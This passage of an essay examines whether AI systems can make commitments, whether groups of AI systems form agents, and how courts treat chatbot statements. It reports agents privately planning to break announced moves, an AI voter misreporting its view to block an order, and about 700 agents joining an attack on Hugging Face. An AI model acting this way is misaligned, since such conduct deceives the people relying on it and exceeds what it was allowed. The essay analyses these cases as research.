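The implications for commitment are less clear than they seem. Because an avowal is a decision rather than a report, someone who is very bad at explaining her past choices may still turn up on Friday when she said she would. Someone with excellent insight into her own habits might accurately say, "I'll probably let you down," and she would be unreliable despite knowing herself well.

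The agents in the repeated games behaved rather like that second person. In the games where GPT and Llama broke the most announcements, they had planned over 90% of the breaches privately. An agent would write that it was going to announce one move and make another, and then it did. Shi and colleagues warn that the plan is itself generated text and might not reveal the underlying process. Still, the plan predicted the agent's behavior very well, even though other players could not rely on its announcements.

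Introspection experiments are therefore weaker evidence about avowal than they seem. If a model misdescribes its priorities, that is evidence that its reports about its own mind are unreliable. To find out whether it can avow, we would have to test whether saying something changes what it does. Freedman and Toni's method would suit this well. We could have the model say "I'll put safety first", leave the statement in its context, and estimate again how much weight it gives each factor when choosing. If the weight on safety rises and stays up over many choices, including ones where another factor strongly favors a different option, the statement has done what an avowal should do, whether or not the model cared about safety beforehand.

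A speaker with no self-knowledge will make reckless commitments. People who don't realise how busy they are promise too much, and their friends learn to discount what they say. But the knowledge they lack is mostly about what they will be able to do. Before the caterer's assistant promises to hold a price, it needs to know whether it can write to the booking system and whether the instance that answers on Thursday will look there, but it doesn't need to detect its own hidden motives.

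Developers can tell a model how it operates. Tang and colleagues added a few factual sentences to the instructions of their small models, explaining for instance that the models ran only when the user wrote and remembered nothing afterwards. When the models had no tools, this cut the share of failed replies nearly in half, to 25.0%, mostly because they now replied that they couldn't do what the user wanted. When the models had a scheduler, the same kind of explanation made almost no difference, because it didn't include an instruction to use the scheduler.

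## When does a collection of AI systems form an agent of its own?

A wholesaler uses three AI systems to decide whether to order olive oil from a new supplier. Each system judges whether the supplier is reliable, whether the price is within budget, and whether both of these hold, in which case the wholesaler should sign. System A concludes that it should. B finds the price too high, and C doubts that the supplier is reliable.

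| | "The supplier is reliable" | "The price is within budget" | "Both hold, so sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each system's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the wholesaler adopted them as its own, it would have to tell the supplier that he had passed both tests, that passing both was enough to win the order, and that he hadn't won it.

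Legal scholars were the first to notice what philosophers call the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, repeat an example by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he did what it prohibited. One judge thinks the contract was valid but he didn't do what it prohibited, another thinks he did but the contract wasn't valid, and the third thinks the contract was valid and he broke it. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they instead vote separately on whether the contract was valid and whether he did what it prohibited, he loses, because two of the three judges say yes to each question.

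A group can even accept every reason for doing something that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the guard, although two of the three accept each claim.

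The votes can also be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The wholesaler's systems could similarly contradict their earlier decisions if they approved the supplier in January and the price in June, then refused the order in September without looking at the earlier votes.

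### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

One might hope that some other voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule does if it has to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for any combination of views the members might hold, provided each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: the rule must give every member's views equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement must depend only on who accepts that statement, and the same pattern of support must lead to the same verdict on every statement.

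No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if, for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation, consistent if the group never accepts both, and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. The theorem covers any group of two or more members that judges two separate statements and whether both are true.

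The olive oil vote shows how the proof works. Two systems accept "the supplier is reliable", two accept "the price is within budget", and two accept "these don't both hold". Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat statements with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true, which contradicts its rejection of each.

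Groups that estimate quantities have a similar problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe three economists who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each economist multiplies correctly, but the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead doesn't remove the mismatch. Dietrich and List prove a more general impossibility theorem that covers cases like this, and point out that the same problem arises when somebody combines the inputs of several AI agents.

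Some theorists have tried changing the logic. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a result by Porello that majority voting is consistent under some non-classical logics, and one by Wen that a similar impossibility persists in another family of logics. Changing the logic is unlikely to help the wholesaler, because the supplier will probably interpret the letter using ordinary logic.

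In practice, groups give up one of the conditions. If the wholesaler gives up anonymity, it can let system A decide everything. If it gives up completeness, it can accept only statements whose support exceeds a set threshold. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* connected statements avoids inconsistency if it requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. For the wholesaler's three statements, the threshold is two-thirds, so all three systems would have to agree. They don't agree on anything in the table, so the wholesaler would have no view about the supplier, the price or the order.

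A third option is to give up systematicity by voting only on reliability and price, then working out from the results whether to sign. This is easy to program, and the verdicts are always consistent. But suppose system B judges the price too high and predicts that it will be outvoted on price. It can still block the contract by falsely voting that the supplier is unreliable, because the supplier then fails that test by two votes to one. The wholesaler will tell the supplier that it found him unreliable, although two of its three systems judged him reliable.

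Dietrich and List show that this weakness is hard to avoid. If three or more questions are connected in this way, no rule can guarantee consistent verdicts, treat voters and opposing views even-handedly, and avoid ever rewarding a voter for misreporting its view. They add that voters may lack the information about one another's views needed to exploit this, or may care about being truthful. AI systems that read each other's answers before voting have that information, so a firm that relies on their votes has more reason to care whether they vote honestly.

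### Repairing the result

Pettit prefers a procedure that does not fix in advance which vote to overturn. The members take a straw vote on each statement as it comes up and check whether the result contradicts what the group has already accepted. If it does, they identify the statements that produce the contradiction, decide which one to give up, and confirm the revised set. If they can't agree on the revision, they try again.

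In the olive oil case, the straw votes are yes, yes and no, and the check shows that they are inconsistent. The three systems can fix this by signing, by deciding that the supplier is unreliable, or by deciding that the price is over budget. Suppose the wholesaler has already told the supplier that he passed the reliability check. The systems then have a good reason to keep that judgement. Of the other two options, they choose to treat the price as over budget, because it is easier to place an order later than to get out of a contract.

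Only B thought the price was too high, but this is now the wholesaler's view, and A and C have to act on it. If the supplier asks why he didn't get the order, A should say the price was too high. If he then offers a price clearly within budget, the wholesaler should be willing to buy. A and C don't have to change their own minds, just as an officer who signs a loan doesn't have to think it is a good idea.

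A group could leave the contradiction in place if it didn't want anyone to rely on it. But the supplier can't plan around a wholesaler that holds all three majority views, because he could cite the first two to show that it should place the order, and the wholesaler could cite the third to justify refusing. Others can't hold a group to its word if its statements support either choice.

Software that detects the contradiction is easy to write, but deciding which statement to give up is harder. List and Pettit explain that no fixed order of priority will always be right, because people disagree about which statements should serve as premises. One person may be sure about the supplier and the price and infer that the wholesaler should sign. Another may be sure that signing would be a mistake and infer that something must be wrong with the supplier or the price. To choose, the group has to weigh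 the evidence for each statement and consider who has already relied on it.

### Does a group only borrow its mind?

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that a crowd becomes a single person only by having a representative, either a monarch or an assembly, whose words count as everyone's. This is the basis for his view that a group has no mind apart from its representative's.

An assembly seems an awkward representative because it is itself a crowd that needs something to unify it. *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes’s Leviathan* defends Hobbes on this point, arguing that a decision procedure that meets certain criteria can represent and unify the assembly, which can then represent everyone else.

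The olive oil table shows the kind of contradiction behind Pettit's reply to Hobbes. In the case of the electrocution guard, it is even harder to say whose judgment the group is following. If the employees vote only on their three reasons and follow the results, they will buy the guard, although none of them thinks they should.

A follower of Hobbes could answer that the employees vote on the reasons, the rule supplies the conclusion, and the group borrows its mind in pieces from several people. That seems a fair description of a group that mechanically applies the same rule every time. A spreadsheet could also produce a view that no member holds, so such a view is weaker evidence of a separate mind than it first appears.

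Pettit's case is stronger for a group whose earlier judgements affect its later ones. When the wholesaler's systems keep the judgement that the supplier is reliable because the wholesaler has already announced it, they are responding to a fact about the wholesaler, even though each system might judge differently if it were deciding only for itself. A spreadsheet that worked out each order from that day's votes would ignore earlier judgements, so its results in June could contradict its results in January. The best reason to attribute a mind to a collection of AI systems would therefore be that it keeps track of its own views and corrects them.

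### Bosses, juries, debates and marketplaces

Developers combine AI systems in several ways, and few of these designs include anything like the straw-vote procedure.

In one common design, a single system directs the others or draws conclusions from their work. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tests a version in which a representative agent must turn its peers' answers into "one final conclusion". The representative is close to Hobbes's monarch because the other agents advise and it decides, so the group is exactly as consistent as the representative. The group may well be an agent, but for most purposes we could treat it as the representative with well-informed assistants. The group is less like a monarchy if other agents can overrule the representative, for example if a budget system can block any payment it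 hasn't approved.

The representative in those tests answered multiple-choice questions and was instructed not to explain its answers. That is sensible in a quiz, but a supplier who has lost an order will want an explanation. If the representative can't say which advice it followed and why, the supplier has no way to challenge the decision.

Other designs count votes, such as the panels in *SLMJury* (2026), where three small language models judge whether an answer to a problem is correct. The panel adopts any verdict that at least two models support, and otherwise records the case as undefined. A single yes-or-no question can't create a discursive dilemma, so testing one question at a time will never reveal one. A firm that used such panels for connected decisions could accumulate many contradictions without any panel detecting them.

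*SLMJury* also describes a form of debate. Each of three models receives its own previous verdict and those of the other two, criticises them and revises its answer. The debate ends when all three agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, the majority verdict stands. This resembles List and Pettit's convergence strategy, in which members talk until their views are similar enough for majority voting to give consistent results. If the models agree on every connected question and each is consistent, the group will be too. If they don't agree, the group faces the dilemma again in the final majority vote.

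Agreement can also be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which one of three agents reads the others' reasoning and notices a mistake in its own. The answers become 13, 17 and 13, which makes 13 the new majority answer. The paper argues that a system needs some way to distinguish a stable consensus from answers that happen to coincide in one round. Companies use signatures or meeting minutes to show when they have decided. Without something similar, the wholesaler's systems might accept an offer in the second round of a debate and reverse that decision by the third.

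It would help if researchers were clearer about what counts as agreement. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) finds that researchers don't always seem to use the terms "consensus" and "majority voting" consistently, and that they rarely compare one multi-agent system with another. It also concludes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that there is no optimal way for such groups to decide. This goes too far, because Arrow's theorem is about combining people's rankings of options. When three systems are checking a sum, there is a right answer, and a method that finds it more often is better.

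On an open platform, agents with different owners trade goods or post messages. If thousands of them predict a bad olive harvest, saying that the platform expects one only summarises their posts, much like saying what a market thinks. The platform has no procedure for adopting or withdrawing the prediction. The company that runs the platform is probably a group agent, but it hasn't made the prediction either. A smaller group on the platform could be an agent if, for example, some of the buyers formed a purchasing club with rules, shared funds and a system authorised to negotiate for all of them.

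### Do copies add anything?

In 1907, Francis Galton reported that around 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List use the story to show how a group can do better than most of its members. But if all the visitors had been copies of one person who always made the same guess, the median would have been that guess, and the group would have been no more accurate than any one of them.

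The same applies to copies of a model. Suppose a model judges suppliers correctly 80% of the time. Three systems with that accuracy whose mistakes are independent would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. Three copies that always agree, or a thousand, would still be right only 80% of the time. Such copies could never face a discursive dilemma, but only because their majority view is always the model's own view.

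Real copies don't always agree, because developers usually add some randomness to how a model's words are selected. Taking a majority can remove occasional mistakes, but not one that the model makes nearly every time. Dietrich and List prove something similar for groups whose members share evidence or other influences. If the members tend to be right, larger groups are more reliable, but their reliability usually stays below 100% however many members join, because the shared evidence is sometimes misleading. For example, if a supplier sends a forged reference, a thousand copies that read it may all treat it as genuine.

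Using different models only partly solves this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about the Colombian legal system. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer.

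That comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because a firm may not know in advance which model is best for its questions, and the fifteen models included weaker ones. It still shows that agreement among different models can be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. A firm that defends a decision by citing the approval of fifteen systems may have little more justification than if it had asked one.

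Copies of an AI system can also be useful when they have different information. One copy might read the supplier's safety records, another the wholesaler's accounts and another its correspondence. Their combined decision could then depend on facts that no single copy knows in full, and they might disagree even though they share the same weights. Whether they form an agent of their own depends on how they combine those facts and what happens when their conclusions conflict. A human firm whose employees had identical training and opinions could still need a procedure for combining what they found out.

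### How groups of models behave in experiments

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) looks at whether discussion among agents changes a model's opinions. It compares each group's majority stance with the answer the underlying model gives when researchers ask it directly. The two usually match, and in those cases we could mostly have predicted the group's view from the model's answer alone.

The groups did sometimes reach a different conclusion, but it wasn't an improvement. The researchers took uncontroversial cases from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral situations, and kept those that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After several agents discussed these cases, the final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of them. The researchers attribute this to facts dropping out during the discussion. Because the single model had judged every case correctly, this part of the study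 could only detect harm from discussion, not how often a group corrects a model's mistake.

It does show that a group can behave differently from its members without being an agent. When people pass a story along a line, the story often changes, but the group hasn't formed a view about what happened. If the agents had noticed that an important fact was missing, gone back to the record and changed the verdict, that would have been better evidence of a group forming a view.

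*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports on 1,980 discussions, each among five agents, using eleven configurations of leading models and twelve topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups did as well as humans on measures of discussion quality. But they made only small gains on the Deliberative Reason Index, mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The index roughly measures whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. In the olive oil vote, B and C agree about what to do but not about the reasons, since both reject the order but disagree about both the supplier and the price.

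Discussion can protect a group from the dilemma by removing that kind of mismatch, so the small gains weaken the hope that AI agents will reach consistent collective views by talking. But the index only describes how members' opinions relate to one another. A group could improve its score and still announce two majority verdicts that contradict each other, while a group with a low score could be consistent in public if it checked and repaired its verdicts before announcing them.

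A more direct experiment would give a group of AI systems a series of connected decisions over several weeks. The researchers would choose questions on which majority votes were likely to contradict one another, and replace some of the systems halfway through. They could then check whether the group noticed the contradiction, whether it gave a reason for the judgement it dropped, and whether the new members acted on the judgements it kept. They could also give the same decisions and records to a single model. If that model did just as well, a firm would have little reason to use a group, though the group might still be an agent.

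### Acting together and acting as one

Workers on strike and villagers mending a bridge act together. List calls this joint action and says it isn't enough for group agency. The strikers may share an intention and achieve something none of them could alone, but the agents are still the individual workers. He would attribute agency to the collective itself only if we couldn't explain its behavior well without doing so.

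Suppose the villagers later set up a bridge committee with a budget and a list of repairs. When the only person who knows how to cut stone moves away, the committee hires someone else. When it discovers that it has promised the same money to two builders, it cancels one contract and apologises. After twenty years, none of the original villagers is involved, but the committee still looks after the bridge. By then, it is much easier to explain what happens by saying what the committee wants than by describing each villager's plans. The committee probably became an agent gradually, not on a particular day.

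In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and their reasons for joining varied, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). This was large-scale joint action, but we can't tell from the number of participants whether they formed a group agent. Their different reasons don't settle the question either, because List allows the members of a group agent to disagree about its aims, and a bank's employees work there for all sorts of reasons.

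Better evidence would be that the agents had a procedure for choosing a common goal and pursued the chosen goal even when they had argued for a different one. We would also want to know what they did when two of them reached incompatible conclusions, and whether the others abandoned the rejected conclusion once the group had chosen. Sacrifices for one another would not be enough, since strikers give up wages for one another without necessarily forming a group agent.

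It would also matter whether the goal outlasted the agents that first proposed it, and whether others took over essential work when an agent stopped. Even this continuity could have a simpler explanation, because agents with the same model and similar tasks may independently decide to do the same thing. Investigators could check this by comparing the group with similar agents that had no contact with one another. If the isolated agents behaved in much the same way, attributing a goal to the group would explain very little.

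A group agent of this kind might still be unable to make commitments. Showing that it could would require a case in which one member agreed to something on behalf of the rest, such as leaving a particular system alone, and the others complied because it had agreed.

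## Who is bound when a company's AI system speaks for it?

Suppose the caterer whose AI assistant offered to hold a price of £40 a head refuses to honour it when the customer accepts, because nobody at the firm had agreed to it. A court could settle the dispute by asking whether the assistant's words count in law as the caterer's, much as courts have long asked about the words of clerks and company directors. It would not have to decide whether the assistant itself can promise anything.

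If a sales manager had made the offer, she might have had *actual authority*. She would have had it if the caterer had told her she could set prices, or had given her a job that normally includes setting them, and her agreement would then have counted as the caterer's.

She might also have had *apparent authority*. Suppose the owner had privately told her never to go below £45. The caterer would still have to honour the £40 if it led the customer to believe that the manager could set prices, for example by giving her that job title, and the customer reasonably relied on this. The impression has to come from the caterer, because otherwise people could acquire authority just by claiming it. A customer who knew about the limit, or had good reason to suspect it, can't rely on apparent authority.

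The legal doctrine of apparent authority makes a company answerable for more than Pettit's account suggests. In his account, spokespersons speak for a company because its rules authorise them to. But the law sometimes holds a company to statements its rules prohibited, because outsiders usually can't see those rules and the company chose who would deal with them.

A company can also be liable for *negligent misstatement*, which needn't involve a promise. Suppose the manager says that the hall allows music until midnight, when it has to be quiet by ten. If the manager should have checked, and the customer reasonably relied on her and paid a band for the extra two hours, the caterer may have to compensate the customer. This compensation aims to put the customer where she would have been if nobody had misinformed her, whereas for a broken contract she would get the value of what the caterer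 promised. Taking reasonable care is a defence to negligence, but usually not to breaking a contract.

### How a tool can carry a promise

In law, an agent is a person who can change someone else's legal position by dealing with outsiders on their behalf. The caterer's AI assistant might be an agent in the philosophers' sense, but it isn't a person in law, so it can't be the caterer's legal agent.

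An AI system doesn't need to be a company's agent for the company to be bound by what it says. If a caterer posts a signed offer, the offer is the caterer's, even though the envelope isn't its agent. Machines can also complete a contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal recalled how the English judge Lord Denning explained buying a ticket from an automatic machine. The owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in.

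The owner of a ticket machine has at least fixed the price in advance. The Singapore judges also discussed an English case about software that calculated insurance quotes and issued policies. An insurer was bound by a policy even before it knew the policy existed, because it had set the criteria and invited brokers to use the software to make contracts.

This resembles the philosophers' proxy accounts of machine speech, but it doesn't require a theory of what the machine is doing. The law can treat the assistant's message as the caterer's offer because the caterer chose to deal with customers through the assistant. But if the assistant is a tool, it has no authority, so courts can't ask whether it exceeded its authority, as they would with an employee. They need some other way to decide when the caterer isn't bound by what the assistant says.

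### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply included a link to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

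Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

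Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

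The idea that the chatbot should answer for itself was therefore Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. Air Canada's actual argument was broader, because it would have covered human staff too. A company can speak only through its representatives, so if it weren't liable for anything they said, it could hardly be answerable for its word.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, also called negligent misstatement. Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

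Rivers put the total price of the two flights at $1,630.36, although the ticket prices in his decision add up to $10 more. He calculated that the flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fares, including taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total award to $812.02. Moffatt had asked for $880, assuming that the $380 fares included taxes.

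### What the decision leaves open

The decision is weak authority because the tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today notes, and courts don't have to follow it. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether it would matter if nobody could have predicted the chatbot's answer.

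Rivers also found only that the airline had been careless, and he said very little about what a careful airline would have done. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and so was not at fault for a rare mistake. That defence would be weak if the chatbot's words were part of the contract, but Rivers didn't decide whether they were.

He awarded Moffatt the discount that the chatbot had described, which makes this difference easy to miss. Suppose a passenger could never have qualified for the discount and would have flown at full price anyway. Accurate information would have saved that passenger nothing, so a claim for negligence would probably fail. But if the airline had promised the discount in a binding contract, it would still owe the passenger that discount.

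### Are an AI system's statements the company's own?

German courts have considered more directly whose statement an AI system's output is. In August 2025, the X account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to the post, Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked for an injunction.

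The regional court in Hamburg, LG Hamburg (2025), granted an injunction against xAI in September. It held that the company operating the account had to answer for the AI system's posts, and had in any case made them its own by presenting them on the account. The judges also rejected the idea that readers wouldn't take a post as a factual claim because an AI system wrote it. Grok claimed that its statements were based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* describes the order as a preliminary injunction. The court made it without a hearing and without serious argument from xAI, which had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the disputed claim was true.

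In Munich, two related publishing companies complained about the AI overviews that appear above Google's search results. The overviews associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps, using information that the publishers said came from pages about other companies. Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and so was liable only if it failed to act after someone told it about an obvious violation.

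In May 2026, LG München I (2026) held that the overviews were Google's own content and not mere search results. Google was therefore directly liable for false claims in them and couldn't use the protection that EU law gives to companies that host other people's material. The court applied ordinary German law on a company's reputation rather than the EU's AI Act, because the parts of the Act already in force only gave people a way to complain to a regulator, in addition to their existing remedies. This was also an interim case, but the court heard both sides and rejected some of the publishers' requests.

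These cases are about assertions, not commitments. Nobody had promised Campact or the publishers anything; they complained that other people might believe what the AI systems had said about them. Still, the judgments make it harder for a company to argue that it merely passed on an AI system's statement. Löhr worries that a chatbot's speech may leave nobody responsible, but in both cases the court held the company responsible without claiming that anyone there had written or foreseen the words.

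### Contracts that nobody read

The customer who accepted £40 a head wants the caterer to honour a contract, but the caterer may reply that no human approved it. American law addressed this objection through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, approved the Act in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

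The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. Under the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, such as the caterer's customer. The terms depend on ordinary contract law, as Colorado's *Automated transaction* states.

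The commissioners described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, whose user is generally responsible for the results. It isn't an agent in the legal sense. They also anticipated that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. But they left the rules on mistakes largely to existing law. Under the Act, the objection that nobody approved the £40 offer therefore fails, but whether the caterer could escape the contract for some other reason remains unsettled.

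The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), goes further in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The commission adopted the text in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly approved a resolution recommending it without a vote that December. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Its main rules are:

- A contract isn't invalid merely because no human being reviewed the automated system's actions.
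- The parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- The user can't disown an action merely because the outcome was unexpected.
- Using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking the law.

UNCITRAL explains that factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action may help to identify the user. If the caterer rents its assistant from a software company, the customer's contract will normally be with the caterer. The caterer may then have a claim against the software company under rules outside the Model Law.

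UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. It avoided the word "decision" in one article so as not to imply that a system makes its own decisions. Treating systems as tools is a way of allocating responsibility that doesn't depend on whether some AI systems have goals in the philosophers' sense, so the caterer would owe the meal at £40 a head either way.

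### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

*Quoine* concerned a contract that no human would knowingly have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Orders on the exchange became scarce. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers, who were trading with borrowed ether, might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

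The seller was a trading firm called B2C2. Its program quoted a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data, while the going rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result.

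Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Four of the five judges looked to what the programmer knew and intended, because both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading software. The question was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

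The legal scholars Low and Mik objected that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. The majority replied that he need only have foreseen the type of mistake. The majority also considered anything that the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Someone who discovers an error and leaves the program running to profit from it therefore can't plead that he was innocent when he wrote the code.

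Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have believed if he had known the circumstances of the trades. It was fairly clear that Boonen would have believed Quoine's system had failed, because he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party had yet relied on them. The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade by program and hadn't reserved a right to review the results.

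The majority's approach offers certainty, which matters a great deal to traders who may resell what they have bought within seconds. But it would be hard to apply to a language model. The engineers who trained the caterer's assistant know nothing about the price of dinners, and the caterer wrote its instructions but didn't choose the words "£40 a head". There may be nobody whose intentions explain that offer. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

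Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the output. The majority's point about later knowledge would still be useful. If the caterer's manager read Monday's transcripts and saw that the assistant was accepting obviously mistaken orders, it wouldn't matter that she had never written any code.

### When the customer should have known

Suppose the caterer has instructed its assistant never to go below £45, and the assistant offers £40 anyway. An ordinary customer can't know about the limit, and £40 is a believable price. The caterer should have to honour the offer, as it would if a sales manager had ignored the same instruction. Under the Model Law, the offer is the caterer's even though the caterer didn't expect it.

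Now suppose the assistant offers a three-course dinner at £4 a head. The Singapore judges discussed a 1939 English case in which a buyer could not enforce a wrongly worded offer because he could not reasonably have thought that the sellers meant it. The same reasoning would release the caterer if an employee had typed £4 instead of £40, and it is hard to see why the customer should be able to hold the caterer to that price because software made the error.

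*Quoine* may help the caterer's customer less than it seems to. The majority thought the exchange's two customers had been mistaken about how it would operate, not about a term of the contract, and the caterer was similarly mistaken about how its assistant would behave. But both programs in *Quoine* did what their designers intended, whereas the assistant broke its instructions. The caterer's customer also saw the price before she accepted it, so a court could decide whether she noticed the mistake without reconstructing a programmer's thoughts.

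UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for such cases. The customer can't rely on the assistant's action if the caterer could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the caterer didn't expect it. The second condition resembles the limit on apparent authority. The first could make it harder for a company that uses AI to avoid being bound than for one that relies on people, because language models are known to produce strange answers sometimes. The customer could argue that the caterer should have expected an absurd price sooner or later.

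A possible reply is that, under UNCITRAL's explanation, judges should consider the particular action and the type of transaction, and the caterer can reasonably expect occasional errors without expecting the assistant to offer a £4 dinner. The caterer would have a much weaker case if the assistant had offered someone else a £4 dinner on Monday and the caterer had left it running. Even then, the caterer might not be bound, because the optional rule leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

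Prices in between are harder to judge. A customer who sees £30 might reasonably think she has found a promotion. A wedding planner who buys from the caterer every month should probably be more suspicious. A customer who got the price by falsely telling the assistant that the owner had approved it knows why it is so low. An employee might have fallen for the same lie, and the caterer shouldn't have to honour the price in either case.

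The customer could ask the assistant whether it is allowed to offer £30. If an employee says "yes, I can approve any discount", that doesn't by itself give her authority, because the impression that she has it must come from the company. But if a chatbot is just part of the company's website, as Rivers held, its answer looks like the caterer's own statement about who can set prices. Taken literally, this would let the assistant extend its own powers in a way that no employee could. It would be better to ask whether the customer could reasonably believe the answer. If the customer had good reason to think the assistant had got the price wrong, she had nearly as much reason to doubt its claim to have authority.

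Dealing with a human has one advantage. An employee who claims authority she doesn't have may be personally liable to a customer who believed her. The assistant can't compensate anyone, so if the caterer isn't bound, the customer will probably bear the loss. This seems acceptable when she should have known the offer was a mistake, but it would be unfair if companies could also avoid being bound whenever an assistant broke an instruction that customers couldn't see.

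### Do disclaimers change the result?

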